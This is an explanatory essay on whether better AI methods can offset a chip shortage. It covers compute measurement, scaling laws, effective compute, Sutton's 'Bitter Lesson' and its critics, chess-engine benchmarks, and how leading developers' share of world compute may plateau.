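# The bitter lesson and the limits of chip supply: can better algorithms outrun a shortage of compute?

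## How chips and better methods combine to produce AI progress

Artificial intelligence improves when developers put more computation into their systems and when researchers find methods that get more out of each unit of it. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation win in the long run over attempts to build human insight into machines by hand. Much now depends on whether developers can keep getting more computation. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its 2026 overview *What you need to know about AI chips* that nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, and that leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get. If chip supply falls behind, progress will have to depend more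 on better methods, and people who study AI disagree about how much those methods can contribute.

### Measuring compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run AI systems, or the hardware capacity to do that calculation. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. Engineers measure the total compute of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

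Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year of continuous use, according to the benchmark figures in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Epoch AI, 2025). Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take a single H100 at full speed roughly 330 to 1,700 years. In practice, chips run well below full speed during training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 percent of peak for the main phase of training, which multiplies the chip-years needed by roughly three to seven.

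Companies run many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. (8-bit numbers are a low-precision format now common in AI.) Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company's data centers held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025.

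The unit is rough because it relies on stated specifications and ignores how quickly a chip can reach its memory or exchange data with neighboring chips. These omissions can make a large difference. In a November 2026 analysis listed among Epoch AI's *AI chips* research, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6 times.

### Three uses for the same chips

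Developers divide their compute among experiments, final training and inference. Experiments include trial runs at various scales, tests of new ideas, the generation of artificial training data, and whole models that are never released. Final training then produces the model that a company releases. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. A company needs to train a finished model only once, because it can copy the model as often as it likes, but inference takes more compute every time anyone uses the model.

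Compute is expensive enough that giving a chip to one of these activities is a real loss to the others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to its stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Compute was the company's largest operating expense and equaled nearly half of that quarter's revenue.

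Final training runs take a small share of what AI developers spend on compute for research and development. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of documents shown to investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. Only about half a billion dollars of the research money went to the final runs behind released models. Denain and Wu put that share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI, and found 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the FLOP performed.

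A developer's total compute can grow even when the amount it spends on one use falls. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. A company with a fixed stock of chips could make its final training runs several times larger by giving up most of its experiments, but it could do this only once, and it would then lack many of the tests it uses to decide what to train. Moving chips from inference to research can also be difficult. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that when a cloud company hosts a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no control over those chips.

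Inference can also replace training to a limited extent, because a model that spends longer on a problem, or makes many attempts and picks the best, performs like a larger one. Epoch AI's *GATE* assumes that each 10- to 100-fold increase in inference compute can substitute for about a 10-fold increase in training compute. This substitution stops working after a few factors of ten, beyond which running the model longer doesn't help with tasks that are still too hard for it.

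### Scaling laws

More training compute improves a model in a fairly predictable way. Researchers measure a language model's "loss", a number for how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and they find that the loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. They call such a curve a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute, L is the loss, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. L₀ is a floor: some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and no amount of compute removes that part. The rest of the loss shrinks as a power of compute. Work from 2020 found power-law behavior of this kind in language models over several orders of magnitude, as the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, noted at the time.

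The exponent b is small, which explains much of the industry's demand for chips. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the gap between the loss and its floor by about 11 percent, and halving the gap takes about a million times the compute. A small drop in loss can still accompany a large gain in what a model can do. Each further cut of the same percentage requires multiplying compute by the same factor, which is why people in this field talk about factors of ten and growth per year, and rarely about amounts added.

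### Putting better methods on the same scale

A better method achieves a lower loss or a higher test score with the same compute. Comparing methods is hard because a five-point gain on a math test may not be equivalent to a five-point gain on a reading test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common measure called the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which an improvement cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

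The researchers start with a model trained as well as possible on an amount of compute C, without the improvement. They then apply the improvement at the same C and measure the higher performance. Next they estimate C′, the compute that the old method would have needed to reach that performance. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

Toolformer is a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times its training compute, on tests of factual knowledge, math and dates. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimated that, on those tests, the method was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. On question answering, their best comparison was with a model that had 7 times the compute, which supports only a lower estimate. Training Toolformer to use the tools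 added about 0.1 percent to the original training compute.

A compute-equivalent gain of 20 on a few tests is worth less than 20 times the training compute, which would improve performance on almost every task. Techniques that produce such gains can also shift demand for chips from training to inference. One technique in the same survey has a second model grade 100 candidate answers and submit the best. Its compute-equivalent gain on a math test was above 26, but each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce, so a company short of chips for inference might benefit little.

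Software progress, often called algorithmic progress, is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability as such improvements accumulate. The second name is a little misleading, since better training data counts too. On a graph of capability against training compute, as Epoch AI describes it in a newsletter post, an improvement shifts the whole curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain. Multiplying physical training compute, C, by the accumulated gain, G, gives effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. In the scaling law above, G × C replaces C.

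That substitution assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. If a new method makes the curve steeper, its gain grows with the size of the training run, so no single value of G is right at every scale. Epoch AI lists this among the limitations of *GATE*, which treats software progress as a single multiplier. Effective compute is a simplification, but it is still the best short description available of how chips and methods combine.

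### Why the two factors multiply

Suppose that in one year a developer's physical training compute quadruples and the efficiency of its methods triples. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. If last year's final training run used 10²⁵ FLOP, this year's uses 4 × 10²⁵ and achieves what would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with last year's methods.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

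log(12) = log(4) + log(3), or in base ten, 1.08 = 0.60 + 0.48

On a log scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of physical compute and efficiency. In this example, chips contribute about 56 percent of the growth and methods about 44 percent. If physical compute stood still and efficiency kept tripling each year, the developer would keep 44 percent of its former pace. Annual growth in effective compute would fall from 12-fold to 3-fold, but this is a slowdown of 56 percent rather than three-quarters because the pace is measured on a log scale.

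With other rates the sums come out as follows. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Physical compute, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 2.8 years |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 4.6 years |
| 1.5× | 8× | 12× | 2.8 years |
| 1× (no growth) | 3× | 3× | 6.3 years |
| 1× (no growth) | 1.5× | 1.5× | 17 years |

Hernandez and Brown made an early attempt at this accounting with real data. They found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Over the same years, Moore's law, the long-running trend toward denser and cheaper circuits, would have made hardware about 11 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain of about 480 times.

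Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute in the largest AI experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. Physical compute in those runs grew about 300,000-fold, leaving a factor of 25 from more efficient algorithms. On a log scale, chips and the money to buy them therefore supplied about four-fifths of the growth. Spending rose enormously in that period, and the proportions could be quite different today. Hernandez and Brown were also unsure how well their measure, which came from image classification, would apply to other tasks.

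A faster chip design helps only the companies that buy the new chips, while a better training method works on every chip a developer already has. This is the main reason to hope that better methods could make up for a chip shortage.

### Whether one factor can carry the other

If growth in physical compute slows, efficiency gains might keep effective compute rising at a useful pace, or they might slow too because they depend on physical compute. The last two rows of the table show these two cases, both with physical compute held constant. A thousandfold rise in effective compute takes about six years if methods keep improving as before, and seventeen if the shortage halves their yearly improvement.

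If chip production stopped growing, the total stock of chips would still increase. For example, if the compute sold each year had long been growing 2.5 times a year and then leveled off, factories would keep delivering at the last year's rate. Ignoring chips that wear out, total installed compute would still grow 1.6 times in the first flat year and about 1.4 times in the second. The effects of a shortage would therefore be gradual unless deliveries fell.

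Four factual questions divide those who expect chip supply to determine the speed of AI progress from those who expect better methods to make up for a shortage. The first is how tight the supply is. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and it is unclear whether factories, memory makers and power grids can sustain that growth. The second is how fast efficiency grows when nobody interferes with it. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. At 2 times a year, better methods could not replace much lost chip growth.

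The other two concern the link between the factors. Some improvements may deliver their full benefit only in ever larger training runs. If so, a developer whose runs stopped growing would lose part of its measured software progress. Researchers may also need more and more experimental compute to find new methods. A chip shortage would then directly slow the search for better methods, even if every method already found kept working at today's scale.

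## Sutton's bitter lesson and its premise of ever cheaper computation

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods are "ultimately the most effective". People who favor training ever larger models often cite him. But his argument assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper, and a long chip shortage could make that assumption false.

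### The argument and its premise

Sutton's first example is chess. Most researchers in computer chess had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mainly on special hardware and very deep search through possible moves. Researchers who had tried to build in human knowledge of chess complained that this was brute force and not how people play.

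Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, but Sutton judges that this work proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched on a large scale. The winning programs also learned, by playing against themselves, to estimate which side was ahead.

In the 1970s DARPA, a US military research agency, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needs much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges, simple solid shapes and other hand-designed features. Modern neural networks learn their features from images and perform much better.

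Sutton draws four observations from this history. Researchers often try to build their knowledge into AI systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researchers. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hinder further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He thinks the two approaches could coexist in principle, but in practice time spent on one leaves less for the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that make extra compute harder to use.

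Search means working through possible actions and their consequences, and learning means adjusting a system in response to data or experience. Sutton singles them out because they seem to keep benefiting from extra compute, however much is available. A faster computer lets a chess program search further ahead, but a rule for placing rooks remains about as useful as before. Searching further ahead takes much more compute. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player has 10 possible moves at every turn, so looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means evaluating a million.

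Sutton's "ultimate reason" for the bitter lesson is Moore's law, or more generally the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation". He says most researchers work as if their compute were fixed, in which case using human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more compute becomes available, and the work on human knowledge loses its value. If compute stopped getting cheaper, this argument would lose its main support.

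### Inventions that put compute to use

Sutton objects to building knowledge of a particular subject, such as chess strategy or the anatomy of speech, into AI systems. He does not object to inventing algorithms, and he wants researchers to invent "meta-methods" that can discover the structure of the world on their own.

In Go, for example, a new algorithm and more compute each made the other more useful. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, judges a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random. It brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. Thompson and colleagues report that in 2008 the developers of the program MoGo combined the algorithm with supercomputers.

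The transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, is an invention of the same type. During training it processes all the words of a passage at once, whereas earlier recurrent networks processed them in order, so it can use many processors at the same time. The design has no built-in grammar or facts. The transformer and increased compute may therefore not be separate explanations for recent progress.

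The essay is therefore a weaker argument against ingenuity than its reputation suggests. A general method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute fits Sutton's advice, and it would help even if the number of chips stopped growing. For example, the more efficient image classifiers that Hernandez and Brown measured still learned from labeled images and had no hand-written rules about what a dog looks like. Sutton's phrase "one of the only ways" allows for such improvements, but he doesn't discuss how large they can be.

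### Three readings of the lesson

People use the essay to support three different claims, and a chip shortage would affect each of them differently.

One reading of the bitter lesson is a generalization about the past, that approaches relying on human knowledge have lost to approaches relying on computation. The computer scientist Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, calls this the "soft" reading. A chip shortage would not change that history, although the history may be less one-sided than Sutton presents it.

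The essay can be read as advice to researchers to choose methods that will benefit from future compute. The value of this advice depends on how much compute they can expect. In *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, a July 2026 interview published by the Chinese journalist 金 (2026), Sutton said that computing power had doubled every 18 months for decades. At that rate, a five-year project ends with about ten times the compute it began with, and a method that can use the extra compute will probably beat a carefully hand-tuned one. If doubling takes twenty years, the same project ends with only 19 percent more compute, and a researcher might do better to build in existing knowledge of the problem.

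The essay also serves as a forecast that more compute will bring more progress. Rogers's "hard" reading, "scale is all you need", is an extreme version of this forecast. Sutton gives no rate of progress or date, and readers cannot derive either from his examples. His argument also doesn't imply that progress would stop without more compute. He compares two ways of working while compute grows, which leaves open how quickly general methods would improve if compute stopped growing.

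### Cheaper chips and higher spending

Sutton's premise is that a unit of computation keeps getting cheaper. A developer can also get more compute by spending more, but that growth depends on how long investors and customers keep paying. Falling prices and higher spending are easy to confuse because both lead to larger training runs.

Game programs give some idea of how much past growth in compute came from falling prices and how much from higher spending. Thompson and colleagues estimated from the reported costs of systems that computation became cheaper at a rate of about 48 percent a year in chess and 117 percent a year in Go, where graphics processors may have helped. The compute that programs used grew more slowly, by 38 percent a year in chess and 95 percent in Go. These trends were estimated separately from patchy records, but they suggest that on average falling prices could have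 covered the whole increase. Spending still rose steeply at times. The cost of chess systems peaked when Deep Blue played Kasparov, then fell as people came to prefer cheaper machines. In Go, it peaked with MoGo's supercomputers and again when AlphaGo, built by Google's AI lab DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

The largest AI training runs grew much more through higher spending than through cheaper computation. Hernandez and Brown attributed an 11-fold hardware gain to Moore's law, which on a log scale is only about a fifth of the 300,000-fold growth in physical compute between 2012 and 2018. The remaining factor of about 27,000 had to come from more chips, longer use of them, or chips that improved faster than Moore's law. AI processors probably did improve faster, so falling prices may account for more than a fifth of the growth, but no plausible correction would make them account for all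 of it.

Since 2024, the computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year through a combination of cheaper chips and higher spending. How much each contributed depends on how quickly chips have become cheaper per operation. If price-performance doubled every 18 months, the pace Sutton mentioned for computing power, it would improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year and account for half of the growth on a log scale. Spending would have to grow by the same factor. If price-performance improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year, spending would have to grow by a factor of about 1.9, and falling prices would account for less than 30 percent of the growth.

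If manufacturing bottlenecks keep chip supply below demand, sellers can charge more, and the price per operation may stop falling even while engineers make each new chip better. Developers with enough money would still increase their compute by outbidding others, but Sutton's premise would have failed for everyone else.

### How much past progress came from compute

Thompson and colleagues tested the historical claim in five fields. They collected records of performance and the computing power used to achieve it, then fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of compute. In chess and Go, they measured performance with Elo ratings, a scale on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent of the points.

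| Field | Data points | Gain from 10 times the compute | Variation in performance that compute accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore exploration drilling at BP | 33 | success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% |

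In every field, steady improvement required exponentially more compute. Scaling laws describe the same pattern in language models, and it fits Sutton's account of why the falling price of compute mattered so much.

The percentages in the last column are harder to interpret. Compute and algorithms improved over the same decades, so a fitted line can attribute gains from better algorithms to compute if the two rose in step. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for compute implicitly include the algorithmic changes needed to use it. They also measured compute in chess by the number of positions a program examines per second, which better code can raise on the same chip, so the 88 percent figure does not show how much chess programs would have improved without new algorithms. The protein estimate rests on only five data points, and the BP figure leaves out a long-term trend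 of drilling getting harder. Compute almost certainly helped, and weather forecasters can test what a computer twice as fast would give them by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours.

Grace (2013) found a more even split between hardware and algorithms in an earlier survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and very noisy evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for around half of that gain. Results for Go looked similar. Across the six fields, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

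An episode from 2008 shows why such estimates are noisy. The top rating on the Swedish computer chess list jumped when the organizers moved to much faster machines, but a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists also recorded large jumps without changing their hardware. Grace concluded that the faster machines and the better program had each produced a large gain.

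Running old and new programs on controlled amounts of compute avoids much of this confusion. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and played it in thousands of games against slower copies of itself and older programs. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer, whereas Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the work more carefully by measuring the program's speed directly on old machines, and revised the estimate from a 1994 computer to a 1997 one. The programs actually available at the time reached that level on home computers only around 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress.

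Hippke (2021) then reversed the test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became about 8 times as fast in those years. The extra speed closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap in Elo, depending on the rating list used, and better algorithms account for the other 50 to 70 percent. Software improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.5 each year, while hardware multiplied it by about 1.3. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, so the proportions could differ in slower ones.

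These results are much less favorable to compute than the 88 percent figure, partly because they cover a period when chess programs were already getting diminishing returns from it. Halving Stockfish 8's compute lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points at about 17 million positions per move, but by 335 points at around 8,000. Faster computers therefore helped enormously early on, but much less by the 2010s. Hippke took the essay to mean that clever algorithms contribute a factor of two or less. Sutton gives no such number, and a factor of 32 in eight years would refute it for chess.

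Even in controlled tests, it can be unclear whether newer software is better in general or just better adapted to bigger computers. A chess program from 2021 may beat an old one on a modern machine mainly because its programmers designed it for that machine. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) proposed splitting progress into bigger computers, better software, and software better adapted to bigger computers. To separate the two software effects, he suggested measuring how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one on old hardware, and how much an old program needs on new hardware. If much of the gain is adaptation, it depended on compute growing, and programmers with only old machines would have found less of it.

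### The objections and how they have held up

Sutton's critics say that he overlooks the human design inside successful systems. A week after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used convolutional networks as his example in *A Better Lesson*. People designed these image-recognition networks to apply the same filter at every position in a picture, so the networks don't have to learn separately that a cat on the left is also a cat on the right. Brooks thought that making a network learn this feature would require many orders of magnitude more computation.

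Sutton had already said that modern vision systems build in only convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so he and Brooks disagree about how much to build in and what. One reader of Brooks's post suggested a good test: useful knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution mostly passes, while a list of hand-drawn edge shapes fails. Brooks's example also matters more when chips are scarce, because a single assumption that reduces the computation needed by several orders of magnitude can help as much as years of growth in chip supply.

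The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen objected to Sutton's version of the chess story. He calls Deep Blue a hybrid because it examined up to 200 million positions a second but judged them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from experts. One feature gave a rook partial credit for standing behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers considered it critical in the second game of the 1997 match. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone, which supports Sutton's claim about the long run. But Nielsen points out that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100, and a researcher has to choose a method now.

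He guessed, without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten any program built with AlphaZero's approach in 1997. Hippke's tests partly support this. Leela Chess Zero, a program of AlphaZero's type, needed about twice Stockfish 8's compute to reach the same level on a 1990s processor, and networks of this kind lost strength faster as machines got slower. Even so, a trained network could have played at about 3,000 Elo on such a processor, above Kasparov's rating. The harder problem in 1997 would have been training the network, which takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it. Specialized methods had the advantage when there was too little compute, as Sutton's concession implies.

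Chess programs still use specialized methods. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) argues that Stockfish, the top program since 2020, is not a general method that exploits computation, because it has always depended on clever chess search. Since version 12 it has also used a neural network to judge positions, so it is another hybrid.

Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, summarized a different objection from the machine-learning researcher Max Welling. A system with few built-in assumptions can fit almost any pattern, including accidental ones, so it needs plenty of data to find the right one. Where data are scarce, Welling wrote, "you will need to use human-knowledge to fill the gaps." He gave self-driving cars as a case in which compute alone would not be enough. This exposes a weakness in Sutton's choice of examples. In chess and Go, a computer can generate games and use the rules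 to determine who won, so more compute produces more data. It cannot generate real traffic accidents, or facts about the world that nobody has recorded.

Brooks agreed that data depend on human effort. A network he described mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a speed-limit sign, an error people avoid because they recognize the red color in any light. He argued that collecting and labeling enough images to correct this would be another way of building in human knowledge. That seems right, though labeling has one advantage over programming each rule, because the same learning method can be reused for the next task.

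Brooks also attacked the premise that computation will keep getting cheaper. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. He added that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, which he considered unsustainable. Nielsen agreed that a slowing Moore's law would gradually weaken the bitter lesson, but he expected specialized chips and three-dimensional designs to help increase computation per unit of cost by another factor of a million or more over a few decades. A millionfold gain in 30 years requires doubling every 18 months, while doubling every twenty years would give less than a threefold gain over the same period.

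So far companies have been willing to pay far more than Brooks thought sustainable, as Anthropic's quarterly compute bill shows. He was right that universities would become unable to afford frontier training. High spending can hide a slower fall in compute prices for some years, but not forever.

### Whether language models follow the lesson

The most successful AI systems since 2019 have been language models, which use enormous amounts of compute and learn mostly from text that people wrote. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He argued that systems that learn from their own experience can keep acquiring data after developers have used up the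 internet, so he expects them to overtake language models, which would then be the latest approach based on human knowledge to lose.

Patel suggested starting with a language model and adding trial-and-error learning. Models trained this way had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton granted that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, where it searches for a proof, but he thought that learning about the physical world was different. He said that researchers in all the earlier cases could also have begun with human knowledge and scaled up afterwards, but in practice they became attached to that knowledge and lost to more scalable methods.

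That argument relies on precedents that differ from language models in an important way. Hand-written chess features did not improve when computers became faster, whereas language models have improved as compute has grown by many orders of magnitude. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilization. He argued that imitation gives a model a base for learning from experience, and he expected language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors closer to Sutton's vision.

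Rogers doubts that a pure version of the lesson can apply to language. Human knowledge is a large part of what a language model represents, and that knowledge has to come from people. She argues that artificial examples can teach a model the form of a summary but cannot supply new facts to put in it. If she is right, some of the improvement in language models that appears to come from more compute actually comes from more and better human text, and extra chips would help less once that text ran out.

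Sutton has since become more critical. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls artificial training data "a big mistake". He and Javed think the world is far too complex for any simulator, so a system must keep learning as it acts. In the interview with 金, he said he was disappointed that the industry had concentrated on human data over the past eight years, since AlphaGo and AlphaZero had already shown how much programs could learn from simulated experience.

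Sutton also said that language models waste energy and compute. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. In 2019, Brooks had used the same figure, the power consumption of a human brain, to argue that Sutton's approach was impractical. Sutton hopes to reach it with more parallel designs that leave data in place, whereas conventional computers keep moving it between memory and processor. If he succeeds, his work will do a great deal to make chips less scarce. But at a conference in Shanghai in July, he said that his proposed design could not be built yet and that general intelligence might be 5, 10 or even 20 years away, according to the Chinese journalist 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

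## The case that chip supply sets the pace

People who expect chip supply to set the speed of AI progress mostly accept that methods will keep improving, but doubt that this will be enough to make up for a shortage of chips. They argue that compute has driven most progress at the frontier, and that the leading companies cannot keep adding it faster than the world makes chips. New factories take years to build, and better methods tend to increase demand for chips.

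### Capability has followed compute

The most direct evidence comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used a regression to divide the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among training compute, release date, developer and factors specific to each model. Release date stands in for methods that spread through the whole industry, and developer for techniques that a company keeps to itself.

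Compute explained about a third of the variation in performance across all 809 models, but 80 to 90 percent among the top models. Ten times the compute raised a typical score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Between the first and last periods in the data, the training compute of the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues infer that progress at the frontier may slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate.

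The 5,000-fold figure probably overstates compute's role. It starts from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, although OpenAI had released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that frontier training runs have grown about 4 to 5 times a year, and at that rate a 5,000-fold rise takes more than five years. The two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the last model in the comparison, would give about a 20-fold rise. Alongside a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, 5,000-fold growth in compute accounts for 81 percent of the combined gain on a log scale, while 20-fold growth accounts for 60 percent.

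Methods matter far more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold over the period. A chip shortage would therefore do little to stop today's abilities from needing less compute over time, and the argument that chips are the limit applies to new abilities.

Compute also supports progress indirectly, through sales. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research produces better models, customers pay to use them, and the revenue pays for more chips. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). A shortage of chips can interrupt this loop at any step.

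### The leading developers are running out of room

The leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore roughly tripled each year, and because newer chips do more calculation per watt, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold each year. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

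OpenAI could do this because it began with a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Those two plus Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI probably still used less than half. The rest went to other developers, running open models, and uses such as recommending posts and advertisements.

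These shares are rough, partly because nobody knows how many of the chips sold were running yet. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of 16 million or slightly more than half of 12 million.

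A developer whose compute grows faster than the world's must eventually run out of room. If its share today is s, its compute grows by a factor of g each year and the world's by a factor of w, then its share reaches a ceiling m after

t = ln(m/s) / ln(g/w) years.

Epoch AI's illustration assumes that the top two companies start with a 20 percent share and that their capacity grows fourfold while the world's grows threefold. The table below adds other assumptions. The lower world rate, 2.5, is the recent growth in new capacity sold each quarter. If sales keep rising at that pace, the growth of the total stock will settle toward the same rate.

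| Developers | Share at end of 2025 | Their growth per year | World growth per year | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 2.5× | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| All five | 38% | 4× | 3× | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| All five | 38% | 4× | 2.5× | 0.6 | 1.6 |

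The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because they assume that all five companies grow as fast as OpenAI has. xAI, for example, has agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. OpenAI may also slow down. It expected its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it had 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, its power capacity would have grown 2.5 times a year and its compute perhaps 3.3 times. If the world's compute grew 2.5 times a year, the top two companies would hold half of the world's AI compute in early 2029 and four-fifths in late 2030, the same dates as in the first row.

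Growth would probably slow well before the developers' share reached 80 percent, because each further gain means outbidding someone who values the chips more highly. Once the share stops rising, the developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's, which would still be rapid by the standards of any other industry.

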